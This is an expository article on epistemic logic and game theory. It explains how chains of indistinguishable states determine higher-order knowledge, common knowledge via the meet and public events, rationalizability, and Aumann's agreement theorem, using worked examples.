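# Chains of indistinguishable states: higher-order knowledge, common knowledge and rationalizability

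## What does it mean to be unable to tell two states apart?

Higher-order knowledge is knowledge of what somebody knows. A driver who sees a green light knows that red means "stop" for the cross traffic, but she has reason to feel safe only if she also knows that the other drivers know it. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi use this example in *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of their textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Logicians, computer scientists and economists study both kinds of knowledge in the same way, by listing the ways things might be and recording, for each person, which of them that person cannot tell apart. Suppose that Ann cannot tell the actual situation from a second one, and that if the second were actual, Bob could not tell it from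 a third. Then the third situation affects what Ann knows about Bob's knowledge, even if she can rule it out herself. Game theorists use such chains to work out what players may choose when each of them is rational, knows that the others are, and knows that they know it.

Several people built the framework, for different purposes. G. H. von Wright began the formal study of the logic of knowledge in 1951. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) then proposed that a person knows whatever is true in every possible world compatible with their information, an interpretation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) treats as foundational. Saul Kripke, Stig Kanger and Hintikka had published the general theory of possible worlds around the end of the 1950s. Unlike Rudolf Carnap's earlier work, it included a relation specifying which worlds are possible from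 which, according to *Modal Logic*, an article on Encyclopedia.com. Common knowledge has a separate history. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in *Convention* (1969), although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) credits Morris Friedell with the first mathematical one, in a 1967 technical report. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) put the idea into the form that most game theorists still use.

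### States, events and possibility sets

A *state* is a full description of one way things might be, including the facts at issue and what each agent knows about them. An *event* is a set of states, and it holds at a state if it contains that state. For example, the event "There is a hen in the yard" is the set of all states in which there is a hen in the yard.

The hen in this example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic logic. Zoe can hear the yard but cannot see it. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and it may or may not contain a dog, which makes four states. The hen never stops clucking and the dog never barks, so Zoe can tell the two states with a hen from the two without, but she cannot tell the states within each pair apart. Suppose there is a hen and no dog. Zoe knows that there is a hen, because both of the states she cannot tell apart have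 a hen in them. She does not know that there is a dog, but she does not know that there is no dog either, which shows that failing to know something is weaker than knowing that it is false.

For the general definition, write P_i(ω) for agent i's *possibility set* at the state ω: the states that i does not rule out there. The agent knows an event E at ω if E holds throughout that set. Collecting all the states at which this is so gives the *knowledge operator*

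K_i E = {ω : P_i(ω) ⊆ E}.

The knowledge operator takes an event and returns an event. "Ann knows that there is a hen" is a set of states, just as "there is a hen" is, so Bob can know it or fail to know it, and knowledge about knowledge needs no further definitions.

Aumann's paper gives an abstract example with four states and two people. We can illustrate it with a box that holds one, two, three or four coins. Ann (agent 1) lifts the box and can tell only whether it holds more than two coins. Bob (agent 2) glances at it and can tell only whether it is full (four coins).

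| State | Coins | What Ann considers possible | What Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | α, β | α, β, γ |
| β | 2 | α, β | α, β, γ |
| γ | 3 | γ, δ | α, β, γ |
| δ | 4 | γ, δ | δ |

The event that the box is not full is E = {α, β, γ}. Ann knows E at α and β, where her possibility set lies inside E, so K_1 E = {α, β}. At γ, E is true but she does not know it, because as far as she can tell, the box might hold four coins. Bob knows E whenever it is true, so K_2 E = {α, β, γ}. The event that there are at most two coins is F = {α, β}. Ann knows F whenever it is true, but Bob never knows it, so K_2 F is empty.

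### What a partition assumes

In the table, each agent's possibility sets divide the states into cells, with every state in exactly one cell. Ann's cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}; Bob's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}. Such a division is called a *partition*, and a model in which every agent has one is a *partitional model*.

Using a partition means making three assumptions about the relation of being unable to tell two states apart. The relation is reflexive, meaning that each state is possible at itself, because no information could separate a state from itself. It is symmetric, so if Ann cannot exclude β at α, she cannot exclude α at β. It is also transitive, so if she cannot tell α from β and cannot tell β from γ, she cannot tell α from γ. Transitivity applies to each agent separately. In the coin example, Ann cannot tell α from β and Bob cannot tell β from γ, yet Ann can tell α from γ.

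These assumptions have consequences for knowledge, and the proofs take a line each.

- What an agent knows is true. If P_i(ω) lies inside E, then so does ω, because ω belongs to P_i(ω).
- What an agent knows, the agent knows that they know. Every state in a cell has that same cell as its possibility set. So if the cell lies inside E, the agent knows E at every state of the cell, and the cell lies inside K_i E.
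- What an agent does not know, the agent knows that they do not know. If the cell sticks out of E, it does so whichever of its states is the actual one, and the agent fails to know E at all of them.

Philosophers call the second property positive introspection and the third negative introspection. Negative introspection is the one people tend to doubt, because it rules out being ignorant of a fact without realising it. It depends on symmetry and transitivity together. If x and y are both possible at ω, then by symmetry ω is possible at x, and by transitivity so is y. Giving up any one of the properties means giving up the partition as well, and models with weaker assumptions exist.

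These models have a further drawback, which does not depend on partitions. If E is contained in F, then an agent who knows E also knows F, by the definition of K_i. Agents therefore know every logical consequence of what they know, however hard it would be to derive. This property is called logical omniscience, and *Introduction and Overview* concedes that it is not reasonable in general. The paper holds that there is no "right" model of knowledge, only models that suit some applications and not others. That view seems sensible here. The partitional model describes ideal reasoners, and it is most useful for working out what would follow if people were limited only by their information.

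The model also assumes that Ann knows how Bob gets his information, and that Bob knows she knows this. Aumann acknowledges this but argues that the assumption involves no loss of generality, because a full description of a state includes how information reaches each person. If Ann is unsure whether Bob can see the box, the list of states is too short and should include some in which he cannot.

### Belief

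A partition cannot represent false beliefs. To model belief, one lets the possibility set leave out the actual state. Suppose that the box holds three coins, but Ann misjudges its weight and considers only α and β possible. At γ, she then wrongly believes that there are at most two coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the usual requirements for belief. An agent must consider at least one state possible, which stops them from believing contradictions, and both kinds of introspection still hold. Only the requirement that beliefs be true is dropped. Adding it back, by requiring each state to be possible at itself, gives a partition again.

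A second difference is that an agent may be unable to exclude a state and still give it probability zero. If Bob at α gives γ probability zero, he is certain, correctly, that there are at most two coins. But he does not know it, because γ is still in his possibility set. Much of game theory identifies belief with probability one, so the difference between certainty and knowledge matters there.

### Games and rounds of elimination

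A *game in strategic form* consists of a list of players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The players choose without seeing one another's choices. The following game comes from Bonanno's (2015) handbook chapter *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*. Ann picks the column and Bob the row, and each cell gives Ann's payoff first.

| | A | B | C | D |
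|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | 6, 3 | 5, 4 | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **f** | 4, 4 | 6, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **g** | 4, 1 | 0, 2 | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **h** | 3, 0 | 5, 1 | 4, 0 | 6, 1 |

A *best reply* is a strategy whose payoff is at least as high as any other's, given what the opponent does. If Bob plays e, Ann's best reply is A, which gives her a payoff of 6. A player who is unsure what the opponent will do has a belief, which assigns probabilities to the opponent's strategies. A best reply to that belief is a strategy with the highest expected payoff.

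One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponents do. Here g strictly dominates h for Bob, because g gives him 1, 2, 1 and 3 against Ann's four strategies, while h gives him 0, 1, 0 and 1. A strictly dominated strategy is not a best reply to any belief, because the dominating strategy does better in every case the belief could give weight to.

The dominating strategy may also be a mixture, in which the player leaves the choice among several strategies to chance. Imagine a strategy that always pays 1, alongside one that pays 3 or 0 depending on the opponent and one that pays 0 or 3 in the same two cases. Neither of these two dominates the safe strategy. Tossing a fair coin between them does, with an expected payoff of 1.5 either way. (In Bonanno's table mixtures make no difference.)

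A *round of elimination* removes, for all players at once, every strategy that is strictly dominated in the game that remains. In the table, the first round removes only h. D survived that round only because it does so well against h. With h gone, C strictly dominates D, with payoffs of 5, 3 and 6 against 2, 2 and 3, so the second round removes D. For Bob, f and g had tied at 3 against D, but with D gone f strictly dominates g, so the third round removes g. The fourth round removes C, which was best only against g and which A now strictly dominates. The process stops there, leaving Ann with A and B and Bob with e and f. Each of these four strategies is a best reply to one of the opponent's remaining two. In this game they are also the *rationalizable* strategies, roughly those that a player can defend by beliefs which are themselves defensible in the same way.

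### Rationality as an event

The table so far doesn't specify what the players do or think. A model of the game adds this by assigning each player a strategy at each state. The only restriction is that players know their own choices, so a player's strategy must be the same at all states within any one of that player's cells.

Suppose Ann and Bob inspect the box of coins and then play Bonanno's game, each choosing based on what they found. Ann plays B if the box is light and D if it is heavy. Bob plays h if the box is full and f otherwise.

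| State | Ann plays | Bob plays | Is Ann rational? | Is Bob rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | B | f | yes | yes |
| β | B | f | yes | yes |
| γ | D | f | yes | yes |
| δ | D | h | yes | no |

A player is *rational* at a state if the strategy chosen there is optimal given that player's beliefs at that state. At α and β Ann knows that Bob plays f, and B is her best reply. At γ and δ she does not know whether he plays f or h. D is optimal if she gives h a probability of at least four fifths, so suppose that she does. When the box is not full, Bob considers it possible that Ann plays B and possible that she plays D. If he thinks α, β and γ equally likely, f gives him 3 for certain, while his expected payoff is 8/3 from e, 7/3 from g and 1 from h. At δ Bob is not rational, because he knows that Ann plays D and still plays h, which gives him 1 when f or g would give him 3.

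The event that both players are rational is therefore RAT = {α, β, γ}. We can apply the knowledge operator to it as to any other event, which gives K_1 RAT = {α, β} and K_2 RAT = {α, β, γ}. At γ both players are rational and Bob knows it, but Ann does not. Her choice of D reflects this, since D makes sense only if she thinks Bob might play h, and a rational Bob would never play h.

Bonanno also gives a test of rationality that doesn't use probabilities. Under this test, a choice is irrational only if some other strategy would give a higher payoff at every state the player considers possible. This requirement is weaker, but in this example it picks out the same event.

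A model may need more than one state for the same combination of strategies, because states can also differ in what the players know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory illustrates this with a game in which Ann and Bob each have two strategies. If there are only four states, one for each combination, and each player knows only their own choice, then at every state Ann knows that Bob does not know what she will do. This assumption is unintended, and Ann may have good reason to think that Bob has guessed her choice. To allow for that possibility, the model needs a fifth state with the same strategies as one of the first four, but in which Bob knows Ann's choice.

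All of this carries over from knowledge to belief. Bonanno's own model of the game has five states and allows false beliefs. At the third state, Ann plays A, wrongly expecting Bob to play e, and Bob plays g, wrongly expecting Ann to play D. Each choice is still a best reply to what the player expects, and each player correctly believes that both are rational.

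## How do chains of states describe what one agent knows about another's knowledge?

Suppose the box Ann and Bob inspected holds one coin. Then Ann knows that Bob knows the box is not full, but Bob does not know that Ann knows the box is not full. We can show both by applying the knowledge operator twice. Let E again be the event that the box is not full. Bob knows E whenever it is true, so K_1 K_2 E equals K_1 E, which is {α, β} and contains the actual state, α. But neither of Bob's cells fits inside {α, β}, so K_2 K_1 E is empty.

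We can reach the same answers by stepping from one state to another that an agent cannot rule out. At α, Bob cannot rule out γ, where the box holds three coins, and at γ, Ann cannot rule out δ, where the box is full. So at α, Bob does not know that Ann knows the box is not full. No such route to δ exists if Ann takes the first step, because at α she considers only α and β possible, and at either of them Bob considers only α, β and γ possible. So at α, Ann knows that Bob knows the box is not full.

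A *link* of agent i is a step from a state ω to a state in i's possibility set P_i(ω). A *chain* is a sequence of links, each starting where the previous one ended, and its length is the number of links. A link may lead from a state back to itself. In a partitional model, every agent has such a link at every state.

### The lemma and its proof

**Lemma.** K_i1 K_i2 … K_in E holds at ω exactly when every chain that starts at ω and has links belonging to i1, i2, …, in, in that order, ends in E.

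The proof is by induction on n, the number of operators. For n = 1, the lemma is the definition of the knowledge operator.

Now assume that the lemma holds at every state for strings of n − 1 operators, and let F be the event K_i2 … K_in E. Agent i1 knows F at ω exactly when every state in P_i1(ω) belongs to F. By the assumption, a state belongs to F exactly when every chain from it with links of i2, …, in ends in E. A chain from ω with links of i1, i2, …, in consists of a link of i1 to some state in P_i1(ω), followed by one of those shorter chains. So i1 knows F at ω exactly when every such chain from ω ends in E, which completes the proof.

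The links follow the order of the operators, so the first link belongs to the agent named first, whose knowledge is about everybody else's. Sergot (2008), in *Epistemic Logic and 'Common Knowledge'*, gives the case of two operators, which is in effect the inductive step. The proof does not require a partition, so the lemma also covers agents with false beliefs, although their links may run in only one direction.

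The lemma uses Bob's links to work out what Ann knows. Moscati (2007), in *Interactive and Common Knowledge of Information Partitions*, agrees with Aumann that the model doesn't need the extra assumption that Ann knows how Bob gets his information, but gives a different argument. Because "Bob knows E" is an event, Ann knows it whenever it contains her possibility set, however anyone describes it. Moscati adds that this is a fact about the formal operator, which differs from knowledge in the ordinary sense. In applications, therefore, whether Ann knows how Bob gets his information still matters when judging whether the model fits.

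### Mutual knowledge and the shortest chain

Write K^1 E for the event that everyone knows E, and K^n E for the event that everyone knows K^(n−1) E. K^n E is then mutual knowledge of order n. Everyone knows E at ω exactly when E contains every agent's possibility set there. We can therefore treat "everyone knows" as the knowledge of one imaginary agent, who considers a state possible whenever at least one real agent does. Applying the lemma to a string of n operators, all belonging to this imaginary agent, gives the version for groups: **E is mutual knowledge of order n at ω exactly when every chain of n links from ω ends inside E, whichever agents the links belong to.**

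Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) state this version in *Reasoning About Knowledge*. They call a state reachable in k steps if a path of k links leads to it, where each link belongs to some member of the group. They prove the result by the same kind of induction and note that it holds for arbitrary relations between states. Their lemma is more convenient for finding how far mutual knowledge extends, but unlike the version with named agents, it does not distinguish "Ann knows that Bob knows" from "Bob knows that Ann knows". The two versions are related because mutual knowledge of order n holds exactly when every string of n knowledge operators does. With two agents and n = 2, the strings are K_1 K_1, K_1 K_2, K_2 K_1 and K_2 K_2.

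In a partitional model, some of these strings are redundant. By transitivity, any state that Ann's links reach in two successive steps can also be reached in one, so K_1 K_1 E is the same event as K_1 E. With two agents, only strings that alternate between them can produce new events.

The imaginary agent's relation need not be transitive because, as Sergot notes, combining several transitive relations need not give a transitive one. A link of Bob's followed by one of Ann's may lead to a state that neither could reach alone, which is why "everyone knows" does not imply "everyone knows that everyone knows". If all the agents had the same partition, every chain would stay within one cell, and the orders of mutual knowledge would coincide. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give the example of computer processors whose knowledge depends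 only on the contents of a shared memory.

Partitions also ensure that any state reachable in n links is reachable in n + 1, because we can always add a link from the chain's last state to itself. Mutual knowledge that fails at one order therefore fails at all higher orders.

This makes it natural to measure how far apart two states are by the length of the shortest chain between them. Sakahara and Sato (2019) prove in *An Alternative Set Model of Cognitive Jump* that this length has the usual properties of a distance, including that it is the same in both directions and that a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct route.

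Suppose E is true at ω and the shortest chain from ω to a state outside E has d links. No chain of d − 1 links ends outside E, so E is mutual knowledge of order d − 1. (If d is 1, this means only that E is true.) Some chain of d links ends outside E, so E is not mutual knowledge of order d. To find how far mutual knowledge of an event extends, we only need to find the nearest state where it is false.

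The states a chain can reach depend on which agents' links it uses. Rasmusen (2009), in *Notes on Common Knowledge*, considers seven states and the event E = {1, 2, 3, 7}. Alpha's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, and Beta's are {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {5, 6, 7}. At state 1 both know E. But Alpha has a link from 1 to 2 and Beta has one from 2 to 4, where E is false, so Alpha does not know that Beta knows E, and E is not mutual knowledge of order 2. A third player, Gamma, can tell states 1 to 4 apart. In a group of just Alpha and Gamma, chains from state 1 reach only 1 and 2, so E is mutual knowledge of every order there.

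### Consecutive numbers

Alice and Bob each privately receive a whole number. Both know that the numbers are consecutive and that neither is below zero. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2015) present this riddle in *One Hundred Prisoners and a Light Bulb* and trace it to a card game that J. E. Littlewood described in 1953. In their version, a speaker announces the rules aloud to both players and then whispers a number to each in front of the other, so neither can suspect that the other has missed anything.

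In state (5,6), Alice has 5 and Bob has 6. Let E be the event that both numbers are positive. E is true at (5,6), and each of them knows it, because Alice knows that Bob has 4 or 6, and Bob knows that Alice has 5 or 7.

The shortest chain to a state where E is false is (5,6), (5,4), (3,4), (3,2), (1,2), (1,0). Its links alternate between the two players, starting with Alice.

| Link | Belongs to | In words |
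|---|---|---|
| (5,6) to (5,4) | Alice | Alice has 5, so she cannot rule out that Bob has 4. |
| (5,4) to (3,4) | Bob | If Bob had 4, he could not rule out that Alice has 3. |
| (3,4) to (3,2) | Alice | If Alice had 3, she could not rule out that Bob has 2. |
| (3,2) to (1,2) | Bob | If Bob had 2, he could not rule out that Alice has 1. |
| (1,2) to (1,0) | Alice | If Alice had 1, she could not rule out that Bob has 0. |

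The chain has five links, so E is mutual knowledge of order 4 but not of order 5. No shorter chain exists, because each player has only one alternative at each state. At (5,6), Bob's alternative is (7,6), which leads away from zero.

The chain is easier to turn into a statement about knowledge if we read it backwards, as Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2013) do in a proof about chains in general in *Supplement to Common Knowledge*. At (1,2), Alice does not know E. At (3,2), Bob cannot rule out (1,2), so he does not know that Alice knows E. At (3,4), Alice does not know that Bob knows that she knows E. Two states further back, at (5,6), Alice does not know that Bob knows that Alice knows that Bob knows that Alice knows that both numbers are positive.

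Each link in a chain adds a "cannot rule out", not a "knows". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three diners all have clean faces, but none can see their own. Cathy cannot rule out that she is messy, and if she were, Jennifer could not rule out that both of them were. So Cathy cannot rule out that Jennifer considers it possible that both are messy. The entry wrongly concludes that Cathy knows Jennifer considers this possible. Jennifer does not, because she can see that Cathy is clean.

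The order of the agents matters too. With two players there are 32 strings of five knowledge operators, and at (5,6) all of them hold except the alternating string that starts with Alice. To reach (1,0) in five links, every link must move one state closer, and only one particular player's link can make each move. Alice's must come first, because she has the smaller number and so is the one who has to consider a lower pair. If Bob comes first, his link can at best stay at (5,6), and the next four links reach only (1,2), where E is still true. So Bob does know that Alice knows that Bob knows that Alice knows that Bob knows E. The alternating string that starts with Bob does not fail until it has six operators.

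In general, if the smaller number m is at least 1, the nearest state with a zero is m links away, so E is mutual knowledge of order m − 1 but not of order m. With the numbers 1,000 and 1,001, E is mutual knowledge of order 999. The players do not know the exact order. At (5,6) it is 4, but Alice considers (5,4) possible, where it would be 3, and Bob considers (7,6) possible, where it would be 5.

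We can also find these orders without listing strings, by starting from the states where E is false. Removing from E every state that is one link away from a state outside E leaves K^1 E. In this example, the first removal takes out the pairs whose smaller number is 1. Doing the same to K^1 E takes out the pairs whose smaller number is 2 and leaves K^2 E, and so on. The fifth removal takes out (5,6).

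### Why states that everyone can exclude still matter

The state (1,0) affects what Alice and Bob know at (5,6), even though both can exclude it at once. The same is true of (3,2), which is three links away. By the rule for the shortest chain, "the numbers are not 3 and 2" is mutual knowledge of order 2, so both players know that both of them know it. Yet deleting (3,2) from the model would cut the chain, and E would then wrongly appear to be mutual knowledge of every order.

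Fagin and colleagues make this point with three cards, A, B and C. Two players hold one card each, and the third lies face down. If player 1 has A and player 2 has B, player 1 can rule out the state in which player 1 has B and player 2 has C. But player 1 considers it possible that player 2 has C, and if player 2 had C, player 2 would consider it possible that player 1 has B. The model must therefore include that state to describe what player 1 knows about player 2's knowledge.

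In the riddle, van Ditmarsch and Kooi's players take turns announcing whether they know each other's number, and each announcement removes states. If Alice speaks first at (5,6), she says she does not know Bob's number, which removes only (0,1), a state that no chain from (5,6) reaches. Bob then says he does not know hers either, which removes (1,0), because with a zero he would have known that she had 1. Alice could have predicted his answer, since he would give it with either 4 or 6. But with (1,0) gone, she would know his number at (1,2), so her next "I don't know" removes that state. The next three announcements remove (3,2), (3,4) and (5,4), and Alice then knows that Bob has 6. Each of the last five announcements removed one state of the chain, but she learned his number only from the final one.

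In the muddy children puzzle, k children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. A state records who is muddy, and two states are linked for a child if they differ only in whether that child is muddy. The state in which everyone is clean is therefore k links from the actual state, and Fagin and colleagues conclude that "at least one child is muddy" is mutual knowledge of order k − 1 but not of order k. If there are three children and the first and third are muddy, everyone knows that somebody is muddy. But the first child cannot rule out being clean, in which case the third would see no mud, so the first does not know that the third knows somebody is muddy.

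Here the muddy children's links can come in any order, as long as each muddy child has one. With two muddy children, neither knows that the other knows that somebody is muddy, whereas in the coin example only Bob lacked such knowledge. Halpern and Moses note that when someone repeatedly asks the muddy children whether they know if they are muddy, mutual knowledge of order k is enough for them to work it out, but order k − 1 is not.

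Some events hold in every state that chains can reach from a given starting state. In the numbers example, each link changes one player's number by two or leaves it unchanged, so no chain from (5,6) reaches a state where Alice's number is even. "Alice's number is odd" is therefore mutual knowledge of every finite order at (5,6). *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) notes that Aumann had already connected common knowledge with the set of all states that chains can reach.

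## Why do all finite chains together give common knowledge?

An event E is common knowledge when it is mutual knowledge of every finite order. Written as an event, this is

CK E = K^1 E ∩ K^2 E ∩ K^3 E ∩ …

Checking this order by order ends only if some order fails. At (5,6), "both numbers are positive" passes the first four orders and fails the fifth, but "Alice's number is odd" passes every order, so checking it would never end. Chains replace these infinitely many conditions with one. Let R(ω) denote the set of states reachable from ω, meaning those at the end of some finite chain that starts at ω.

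**Theorem.** E is common knowledge at ω exactly when R(ω) lies inside E.

By the chain lemma, E is mutual knowledge of order n at ω exactly when every chain of n links from ω ends in E. E is therefore common knowledge at ω, meaning mutual knowledge of every order, exactly when every finite chain from ω ends in E. The states where these chains end are the members of R(ω), so the condition is that E contains R(ω). Neither the lemma nor the theorem requires partitions.

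This argument uses only finite chains. If E is not common knowledge, some finite chain leads to a state outside E, and finding that chain is enough to prove that E is not common knowledge.

### The meet

One partition is *coarser* than another if each of its cells is a union of the other's cells. The *meet* of the agents' partitions is the finest partition that is coarser than all of them. Aumann defined E to be common knowledge at ω if E contains the cell of the meet to which ω belongs.

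He then showed that this definition matches the description in words. Let C be Ann's cell at ω. Ann knows E if E contains C. She knows that Bob knows E if E contains every cell of Bob's that intersects C. She knows that Bob knows that she knows E if E contains every cell of hers that intersects one of those cells of Bob's, and so on. A state is therefore reachable if there is a sequence of cells, alternately Ann's and Bob's, in which the first contains ω, the last contains the state, and each intersects the next. Such a sequence corresponds to a chain, because any state in the overlap of two neighbouring cells can end one agent's link and begin the other's.

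It remains to prove that R(ω) is the cell of the meet containing ω. Each state is linked to itself, any chain can be reversed because each link can, and two chains joined end to end form a longer chain. Two reachable sets that share a state are therefore the same set, so the reachable sets form a partition. This partition is coarser than every agent's, because if ω′ is reachable from ω, one more link reaches any state in P_i(ω′).

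To see that it is the finest such partition, take any other partition coarser than every agent's, and let Q be its cell containing ω. A link that starts in Q stays within one agent's cell, which lies entirely inside Q. So no chain from ω leaves Q, and Q contains R(ω). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Lemma 2.15* establishes this last step by induction on chain length.

In the coin example, Bob's cell {α, β, γ} intersects both of Ann's cells, so every state is reachable from every other and the meet has a single cell. However many coins the box holds, Ann and Bob have common knowledge only that the number is between one and four.

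The consecutive numbers give a meet with two cells, which van Ditmarsch and Kooi draw as two separate infinite chains. Alice's number is odd in one and even in the other. The cell containing (5,6) is

{(1,0), (1,2), (3,2), (3,4), (5,4), (5,6), (7,6), …}.

At (5,6) it is therefore common knowledge that Alice's number is odd and Bob's is even, and anything else that is common knowledge there follows from this and the rules. However large the numbers are, it is never common knowledge that both are positive, because one cell contains (1,0) and the other contains (0,1). No upper limit is common knowledge either, because the chain also runs upwards without end. In *Exercises Social Software, Lecture 4, Solutions*, for example, Alice has 3 and Bob has 4. Both know that the numbers are below 6, but it is not common knowledge that they are below 1,000,000.

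### A game that turns on the meet

Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, gives an example in which two players can win money by finding the meet. Abby picks 2, 4 or 6, writes the number just below it on one slip of paper and the number just above it on another, and gives one slip to Bruno and the other to Caroline, who are in separate rooms. Bruno and Caroline each write down a pair of numbers. Both win $1,000 if the pairs match and include Bruno's number, and both lose $1,000 otherwise. They can agree on a plan beforehand.

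The six states, with Bruno's number first, are (1,3), (5,3), (5,7), (3,1), (3,5) and (7,5). Caroline cannot tell (1,3) from (5,3), and Bruno cannot tell (5,3) from (5,7), so these three states make up one cell of the meet. The other three make up the second. Bruno has 1 or 5 in the first cell and 3 or 7 in the second, so the plan that always works is to write 1 and 5 in the first cell and 3 and 7 in the second. A plan to write 1 and 3 if Bruno has 1 or 3, and 5 and 7 if he has 5 or 7, can fail, because if Caroline has 3, she cannot tell whether Bruno has 1 or 5.

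It is also the only plan that always works. Suppose the two always write matching pairs. Caroline holds the same slip at both ends of any of her links, so she writes the same pair at both, and Bruno's pair matches hers. The same is true of Bruno's links. So the pair stays the same throughout a cell of the meet, and it must include every number Bruno could have in that cell.

### How many orders are enough?

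A shortest chain never visits a state twice, because removing the detour would shorten it, so in a model with m states it has at most m − 1 links. In a partitional model, mutual knowledge of order m − 1 means that every state within m − 1 links lies in E. Those are all the reachable states, so mutual knowledge of order m − 1 is common knowledge.

Sometimes fewer orders will do. The coin example has four states, but any two of them are at most two links apart, so order 2 is enough. In other cases every order up to the limit matters. Suppose that the rules of the number riddle also say that neither number exceeds 6. The cell containing (5,6) then has six states in a row, with (5,6) at one end and (1,0) at the other. "Both numbers are positive" is mutual knowledge of order 4 at (5,6), which is one short of the five orders that would make it common knowledge. (The states in the other cell don't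 count.)

Without the cap, no finite order of mutual knowledge is enough for common knowledge in every case. As the numbers get larger, the fact that both are positive becomes mutual knowledge of higher and higher orders, but never common knowledge. Infinite models also raise the question, discussed later, of whether all the finite orders together are enough.

### Public events

Common knowledge can also be defined without orders of knowledge. Milgrom (1981), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Common Knowledge*, used *public events*, which everyone knows whenever they happen. Other writers call such events self-evident, or common truisms. In a partitional model, F is public if F = K^1 F, meaning that no link leads from a state in F to a state outside F. The non-empty public events are therefore the cells of the meet and the unions of those cells.

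**E is common knowledge at ω exactly when some public event contains ω and lies inside E.**

If such an event F exists, no chain from ω can leave it, so R(ω) lies inside F and hence inside E. Conversely, if E is common knowledge at ω, then R(ω) is such an event.

This definition is close to how people often acquire common knowledge, by hearing an announcement together. The muddy children puzzle usually begins with a father telling his children, all together, that at least one of them is muddy. If two of them are, every child already knows this. But it is not yet a public event, because a state with only one muddy child has a link to the state in which everyone is clean. *A Model for Knowledge* represents the father's statement by removing the links to that state, after which the event is public. The chapter also considers what happens if he skips the announcement and just keeps asking the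 children whether they know if they are muddy. In every state they would all answer "no", which would remove no links, so the children would never find out.

Lewis's account in *Convention* has a similar structure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, common knowledge of E rests on a basis, a proposition that everyone knows. Anyone who knows the basis can infer both E and that everyone knows the basis. In a partitional model, a cell of the meet can serve as the basis. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden object that this treatment loses part of Lewis's theory. For Lewis, one state of affairs *indicates* another to a person if having reason to believe the first thereby gives that person reason to believe the second, and set inclusion does not fully capture this relation. Their objection concerns how people come to have common knowledge, so it does not affect the proofs here,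 which take each agent's information as given.

### Common knowledge as a fixed point

Suppose that a waiter spills gravy on a guest and says, "It was my fault." The two are now in a situation in which he has admitted fault and in which both know that they are in that very situation. Gilbert Harman proposed in 1977 that this circularity is what common knowledge consists in, and Jon Barwise later made the idea precise. In the notation used here, common knowledge of E is an event X that satisfies

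X = K^1(E ∩ X).

In words, X holds exactly when everyone knows both E and X. A solution of this equation is called a *fixed point*. The equation may have several, and in a partitional model the empty event is always one of them. Halpern and Moses therefore identify common knowledge with the greatest fixed point, which contains all the others. They find this form useful for defining variants of common knowledge.

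In a partitional model, the fixed points are exactly the public events inside E. If X = K^1(E ∩ X), then X lies inside E ∩ X, because what people know is true. So E ∩ X = X, and the equation becomes X = K^1 X, which means that X is public. Conversely, if X is public and lies inside E, then K^1(E ∩ X) = K^1 X = X.

The union of all the public events inside E is also public, because no link leaves any of them, so it is the greatest fixed point. By the previous result, E is common knowledge at a state exactly when some public event inside E contains that state, that is, when the state is in this union. So in a partitional model, the iterated, reachability, public-event and fixed-point definitions all give the same event.

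### The agreement theorem

Aumann used his definition to prove a theorem about differences of opinion. Suppose that Ann and Bob start with the same probabilities for the states. This shared distribution μ is their *common prior*, and it gives every cell of either partition a positive probability. Each of them then learns which of their own cells contains the actual state, and revises their probability for some event H accordingly. Agent i's *posterior* at ω is

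q_i(ω) = μ(H ∩ P_i(ω)) / μ(P_i(ω)).

**Theorem.** If it is common knowledge at ω that Ann's posterior for H is a and that Bob's is b, then a = b.

Let M be the cell of the meet containing ω. Because the posteriors are common knowledge, Ann's is a at every state in M. M is also a union of whole cells of Ann's, with no overlaps. For each such cell C, the definition of the posterior gives

μ(H ∩ C) = a μ(C).

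Adding these equations over all of Ann's cells in M gives μ(H ∩ M) = a μ(M). M is also a union of Bob's cells, so the same argument gives μ(H ∩ M) = b μ(M). Since μ(M) is positive, a = b.

The reachable set M consists of whole cells for both agents, so the sums cover the same states. Because the posteriors are common knowledge, neither changes anywhere within M. Both posteriors therefore equal the probability of H given M alone, even though Ann and Bob may each know much more than M.

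The theorem rules out common knowledge of the two particular posteriors when they differ, but it can still be common knowledge that two people disagree. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin and that Bob sees how it lands but Ann does not. Ann's posterior for heads is 1/2 and Bob's is either 0 or 1. If all of this is common knowledge, then so is the fact that they disagree, even though Ann does not know Bob's posterior. Bonanno and Nehring (1997) give an example of this kind in *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey*.

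### Knowing each other's posteriors is not enough

Aumann's four-state example, the one behind the box of coins, shows that it would not be enough for each of them to know both numbers. Let the four states be equally likely, and let H be the event that the box holds one coin or four.

| State | Coins | Is H true? | Ann's posterior | Bob's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
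| β | 2 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| γ | 3 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| δ | 4 | yes | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the box holds one coin. Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and they both know this. Ann's posterior is common knowledge because it is the same in every state. Ann knows Bob's posterior because it is 1/3 in both of the states she considers possible, α and β. But Bob does not know that she knows it, because the two-link chain from α through γ to δ, whose first link is Bob's, ends in a state where his posterior would be 1. Bob's posterior is therefore mutual knowledge of order 1 but not of order 2, and they can continue to disagree.

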